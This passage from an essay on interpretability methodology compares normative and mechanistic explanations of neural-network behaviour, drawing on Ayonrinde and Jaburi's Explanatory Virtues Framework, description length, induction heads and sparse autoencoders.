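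Bechtel and Shagrir make a similar case for the middle level, where researchers study organisation apart from the particular parts. Two genes that suppress each other, for example, can act as a switch that needs a strong signal to turn on and stays on until the signal becomes much weaker. The same arrangement would work with different genes. Zednik objects that such an organising principle has no effects beyond those of the physical parts that realise it. He prefers to say that the middle level describes *how* a system works, through its operations, and the lowest level describes *where* those operations take place. In a language model, copying what followed an earlier match is an operation, and the attention heads that do it are its location.

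He and colleagues apply this approach to artificial networks. They argue that explanations at different levels should be consistent, and that each should narrow the search for explanations at the others. Analysing the task reduces the number of algorithms worth looking for, and knowing the architecture rules out algorithms the network can't run. If two levels conflict, researchers should investigate further. He and colleagues mention the worm *C. elegans*, whose complete wiring diagram was not enough to explain its behaviour. They also consider deception by AI systems. Before looking for the responsible circuit, researchers would have to define lying for an AI system and ask what the behaviour achieves. Otherwise they could find a circuit that affects false answers without knowing whether it was involved in deception.

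But consistency is a weak standard. The urn formula is consistent with any circuit that produces the right predictions, so consistency alone gives us little reason to believe it. He and colleagues also accept that a single study may not be able to cover all three levels, so researchers still need to judge each explanation separately before combining them.

The mapping requirement is a reasonable test of claims about how a network works, but it is too strict for normative claims, which are about why the network's behaviour suits its task. Normative claims are still subject to tests that don't refer to parts.

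### Unseen cases and changed conditions

Both kinds of explanation should predict cases that played no role in producing them. Testing a normative explanation means fixing the task, the prior and the limits, then predicting the network's behaviour on new inputs or after new training. Testing a mechanistic explanation means fixing the parts and their functions, then predicting the network's behaviour on new inputs or after new edits.

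Some new cases test an explanation harder than others. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes an explanation's accuracy on the data available at the time from its fruitfulness, which is its success on later data. Later data may resemble the earlier data, or researchers may have looked for cases likely to break the explanation. The held-out points on the urn maps resembled the earlier data. The much longer training runs were a harder test, in which the formula predicted the direction of the change better than its size.

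Woodward's criterion requires an explanation to predict what happens when someone changes the factor that supposedly matters and leaves the rest alone. Accurate prediction from observation isn't enough. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one. Similarly, probes could read the flight model's beliefs in its upper layers, but editing them there had no effect.

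The two kinds of explanation answer different questions of this type. A normative explanation of the urn network should let us predict what would happen with different urns, a different objective or a smaller network, while a mechanistic one should let us predict what would happen if an attention head were missing or an activation came from another sequence. Neither has to answer the other's questions. The urn formula can't predict the effect of removing a particular neuron, but that isn't a fault in an explanation of why the strategy suits the task.

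Weiskopf points out that answering such questions doesn't require the ability to control the system. Astrophysicists can explain why the gas around a black hole behaves like a thick fluid, although they can't manipulate it. But researchers can retrain and edit a small network, so they have less excuse for leaving the answers untested.

### Counting free choices in bits

One way to count the free choices in an explanation is to measure how much it shortens the description of the data:

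$$\text{total length} = L(H) + L(D \mid H)$$

$L(H)$ is the number of bits needed to state the explanation, or hypothesis. $L(D \mid H)$ is the number of bits needed to state the data given the explanation, which mostly means recording where the explanation was wrong. The best explanation has the lowest total of the two.

Suppose a network gives 1,000 yes-or-no answers, with "yes" and "no" equally common. A simple rule takes 100 bits to state and predicts 90% of the answers. Adding 20 special adjustments of 12 bits each raises its accuracy to 95%.

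| Explanation | Bits to state it | Bits for the answers, given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Simple rule | 100 | 469 | **569** |
| Rule with 20 adjustments | 340 | 286 | 626 |
| List of every answer | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

The adjusted rule fits better but has a longer total, because the adjustments take more bits to state than they save. The complete list fits perfectly but explains nothing. With 10,000 answers and the same accuracy, the totals would be 4,790 bits for the simple rule and 3,204 for the adjusted one. The adjustments would be worth including because they would capture a recurring pattern.

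For a normative explanation, $L(H)$ has to include the definition of the task, the prior, the limits and every fitted number. If each number takes 10 bits, the three parameters of the urn formula add 30 bits for each map of behaviour. The earlier method, which estimates the weights at every point, would add over 9,000 bits for many of the maps. A full count for the urn formula would also include the rule for leaving out early training and the special correction in three of the classification conditions, but the formula still needs far fewer fitted numbers.

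For a mechanistic explanation, $L(H)$ has to include the choice of parts, what each one does, and the mapping between activations and variables. Stating which eight of Qwen2.5-7B's 784 attention heads do the copying takes about 62 bits. A trained mapping can take far more. A rotation of 1,000 activations has about half a million adjustable numbers, which take about 5 million bits at 10 bits each, whereas the results of 1,000 swap tests contain at most 1,000 bits.

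Rejecting every trained mapping for that reason would be unfair, since a short program and some data can produce one. Prequential coding, which predicts each item from the ones before it, gives a better estimate. A researcher could train the mapping on the swaps so far, predict the next result, and add up the bits needed to correct the errors. But a complicated mapping might pass this test too, because some of Sutter and colleagues' mappings worked on new examples even with untrained networks. So the researcher also needs to show that the mapping does much better on the trained network than on a random one.

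#### Explanations that are hard to vary

The physicist David Deutsch argues that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that nobody can easily adjust it to accommodate awkward data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation $E$ hard to vary if no small edit increases

$$\log P(\text{data} \mid E) - k(E)$$

where $k$ is some measure of the explanation's complexity. With complexity in bits and a base-two logarithm, this is just the total description length with the sign reversed. Someone who has reached the lowest total in the neighbourhood has an explanation that is hard to vary in this sense.

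On its own, the formula makes it too easy to justify a repair. Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied one predictor's code size by five, which counts as a good edit under the formula because the change took only a few bits to state and greatly improved the fit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore also look at how an edited explanation performs on new data, which here would mean keeping the factor of five and applying it to a new classification condition.

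#### Which kind of simplicity

Description length also depends on the language we write the explanation in and on what we take for granted. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore measure it relative to a background theory. They distinguish it from parsimony, which counts the entities in an explanation, and from Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces the explanation. These measures can rank explanations differently.

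Sparse autoencoders show why the choice matters. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites another network's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers usually prefer one that uses fewer entries at a time. Suppose one dictionary has 1,000 entries and uses 20 of them for a typical input, while another has a million entries and uses 15. The larger dictionary is more parsimonious, but picking out one entry takes about 10 bits in the smaller dictionary and 20 in the larger, so the descriptions take about 200 and 300 bits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that using description length instead of sparsity gave researchers a principled way to choose the dictionary's size.

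### Rivals, scope and risk

A low total is more convincing if other explanations have had the same chance to achieve one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi begin with a case that Wu and colleagues noticed in 2024, in which two research groups analysed the same task and proposed inconsistent mechanisms for the same model, both of which appeared valid. When this happens, each group needs to find a test for which the two explanations predict different results, since tests for which they predict the same result can't show which is right.

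Which rivals an explanation should beat depends on the claim. A normative explanation should beat explanations with other tasks, priors or limits, and also simpler strategies that happen to do well. A mechanistic explanation should beat ones that name other parts or give the same parts a different function. Beating only a weakened version of itself shows that the missing piece mattered, but a different explanation might still do better.

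Explanations also differ in scope. Ayonrinde and Jaburi measure one aspect of it, which they call co-explanation, by comparing how probable an explanation makes several observations together with how probable it makes each one separately. For two observations, this is

$$\log_2 \frac{P(x_1, x_2 \mid E)}{P(x_1 \mid E) \times P(x_2 \mid E)}$$

Suppose an explanation implies that two networks will either both switch strategy early or both switch late, with equal probability. It then assigns a probability of 1/2 to both switching early. It also assigns 1/2 to each network switching early, and the product of those two probabilities is 1/4. If both networks do switch early, the ratio of 1/2 to 1/4 is 2, so the explanation scores one bit for connecting them. An explanation that treated them separately would score zero.

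Normative explanations often have wide scope because a single argument can cover systems with different parts, as it does for normalisation. A mechanistic explanation gains scope when the same part is used in many tasks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite evidence that language models reuse induction heads across tasks. But an explanation can easily gain scope by being vague. For example, the claim that networks learn whatever lowers their loss covers almost every network but predicts very little about any of them.

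For that reason, scope should count in an explanation's favour only if the explanation also makes risky predictions. Suppose one researcher predicts that a network will switch strategy somewhere between 35,000 and 45,000 steps, and another predicts a switch between 1,000 and a million. If each treats every step in the range as equally likely and the switch comes at step 40,000, the narrower prediction gave that result about 100 times the probability, so its success is much stronger evidence. If the switch comes at step 60,000, only the wider prediction is right.

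To expose both kinds of explanation to a comparable risk of being proved wrong, researchers have to specify which behaviour would not be optimal under the normative explanation's stated assumptions, and which edit should change the output if the mechanistic explanation is right. Preferably, they also name a similar edit that shouldn't change it.

### How current methods rate

Ayonrinde and Jaburi combine these criteria and several others in their Explanatory Virtues Framework. They define an explanatory virtue as a property that makes an explanation more likely to be true. They draw their list from Bayesian philosophy of science, Thomas Kuhn, Deutsch, and the older view that explanations should appeal to general laws. For choosing between explanations that meet their definition of mechanistic, they consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary most important.

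They rate four methods. Clustering sorts a network's inputs or activations into groups and treats everything in a group alike. It is testable, and the number of groups controls how simple it is, but it doesn't trace causes. Sparse autoencoders also yield testable explanations, and these have some scope because the same dictionary has to work for many inputs. But they are easy to vary, since researchers can enlarge the dictionary without a clear reason and some entries hardly affect what the network does.

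Circuit explanations tested by causal abstraction do well on falsifiability and on matching the network's behaviour under interventions. They do badly on scope and general laws, because researchers usually study one circuit at a time and have few principles for predicting which circuits a network will contain.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi are most positive about compact proofs, a method for evaluating explanations from other methods. The researcher uses the explanation to prove that the network reaches at least a certain accuracy. For the network that adds two numbers on a 113-hour clock, one could always prove this by running the network on all 12,769 pairs. A correct explanation should allow a proof of nearly as high an accuracy with much less computation. The method therefore favours explanations that are both accurate and simple. Nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees this way for much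 larger models.

These ratings are Ayonrinde and Jaburi's judgements, based on a written rubric. They rate methods, so a particular circuit could be better or worse than the rating for circuits in general. The framework also excludes purely normative explanations from the start, because they don't trace causes step by step. But most of the other virtues don't concern parts, so one could use them as defined to rate the urn formula. Ayonrinde and Jaburi even suggest that work on belief-state geometry could supply some of the general principles that circuit research lacks.

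### What each kind must show alone

A normative explanation also needs evidence, such as results from retraining, that the behaviour occurs because it is optimal. Chirimuuta sets a similar condition for efficient coding. She assumes that evolution, development or short-term adaptation tends to improve the brain's solutions, and leaves the details of that process to others.

A mechanistic explanation must be faithful to the network's internals as well as its output. A correct account of the circuit behind a behaviour is a complete mechanistic explanation even if the behaviour is useless.

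Each of these requirements applies to only one kind of explanation. Finding the urn formula's log odds in an attention head would add a claim about how the network works, but it wouldn't make the formula a better explanation of why the network behaves as it does. Similarly, proving that copying is the best strategy wouldn't make an induction-head account a more accurate description of the network.

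### Three cases

The table applies the criteria to three explanations from earlier sections: the urn formula, the copying heads that Erramilli found in Qwen2.5-7B, and the claim that the Bayes-trained flight model holds and uses an ideal assistant's beliefs.

| | In-context learning (urn formula) | Induction head (Qwen2.5-7B) | Bayes-trained flight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen cases | Very accurate on held-out points, less so on the longest runs | Removing the heads had a large effect on new prompts | 84% agreement with the ideal assistant in new conversations |
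| What if things were different? | More tasks delay the switch, as predicted, but no test has used one set of parameters throughout | Fewer copying heads mean a smaller lead for the right answer | An edited belief had the right effect in 77% of cases, against 50% for a model that never changed its advice |
| Free choices | Three numbers per map, a cut-off and a special correction | Which heads, which prompts and what replaces a head | Which layers and positions to edit, and how strongly |
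| Rivals | Beats reduced versions of itself, but a similar formula remains possible | Beats similar heads in the same layers, but other copying mechanisms remain possible | Random edits do almost nothing, but how the model combines evidence is unclear |
| Scope | Three kinds of task in small networks | Lists of pairs in one model, though other models also have induction heads | One task, with weaker results in a second model |
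| Risk of refutation | High, because more tasks could have made the switch come sooner | Fairly high, though backup heads could have hidden a real effect | High, because the edits could have failed |
| Optimal, and for that reason? | Partly, since the learning-rate schedule also matters | Not part of the claim | Close to optimal, but by imitation |
| Faithful to the internals? | Not part of the claim | Partly, since the full circuit is unknown | Partly, since the last step has had only outside tests |

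The entry "by imitation" means that the flight model behaves as it does because it learned from the recommendations of an ideal assistant. If the assistant had followed a bad rule, the model would presumably have learned that rule instead. One could check this by training a copy of the model on recommendations from an assistant with a deliberately mistaken prior, while keeping the users the same. If the copy made the same errors as the assistant, optimality for the users would not explain its behaviour.

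Induction heads illustrate the opposite problem. There is good evidence that they matter for copying, but the claim that they work by matching a record of the previous token needs further tests on the same model, such as the patching experiment described earlier.

### When the two kinds of explanation conflict

Normative and mechanistic explanations are compatible when they answer different questions, but they compete when they predict different results for the same intervention. To tell which is true, researchers have to settle the assumptions of both explanations and work out what each implies about the intervention. If an explanation implies nothing about the result, the result can't count against it.

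The two kinds of explanation didn't conflict in the drug experiment on normalisation. Under the proposed mechanism, the drug should have abolished the drop in the neuron's response, but it didn't, so the mechanism failed. The result didn't affect the normative explanation, efficient coding, because making the neurons' messages less repetitive would be useful whichever chemical was involved.

Normative and mechanistic explanations conflict in the case of Gibson and colleagues' Markov-chain networks. Suppose someone claims that the best predictor for the data determines how many training chains a network needs before it generalises instead of memorising. Then slowing the induction head's learning should not change this threshold. If the threshold instead depends on the race between circuits, it should rise. It did rise, so the normative claim about the threshold is wrong.

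A supporter of the explanation could add learning speed to the network's limits and redefine the best strategy to match. This is legitimate, but it adds a free choice. The revised explanation would gain support only if someone measured the learning speed separately and used it to predict the threshold in a new experiment. The supporter could also withdraw the claim about the threshold and keep the claim that each strategy approximates a Bayesian predictor, which the experiment did not undermine.

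A mechanistic explanation can be refuted in the same way. Suppose someone claims that a fixed feature of the architecture makes an urn network add one to each count. That explanation is wrong if the network adds five after being retrained, as proposed earlier, on urns for which adding five is best. Some mechanism in the network must still add the five, and the normative explanation doesn't identify it.
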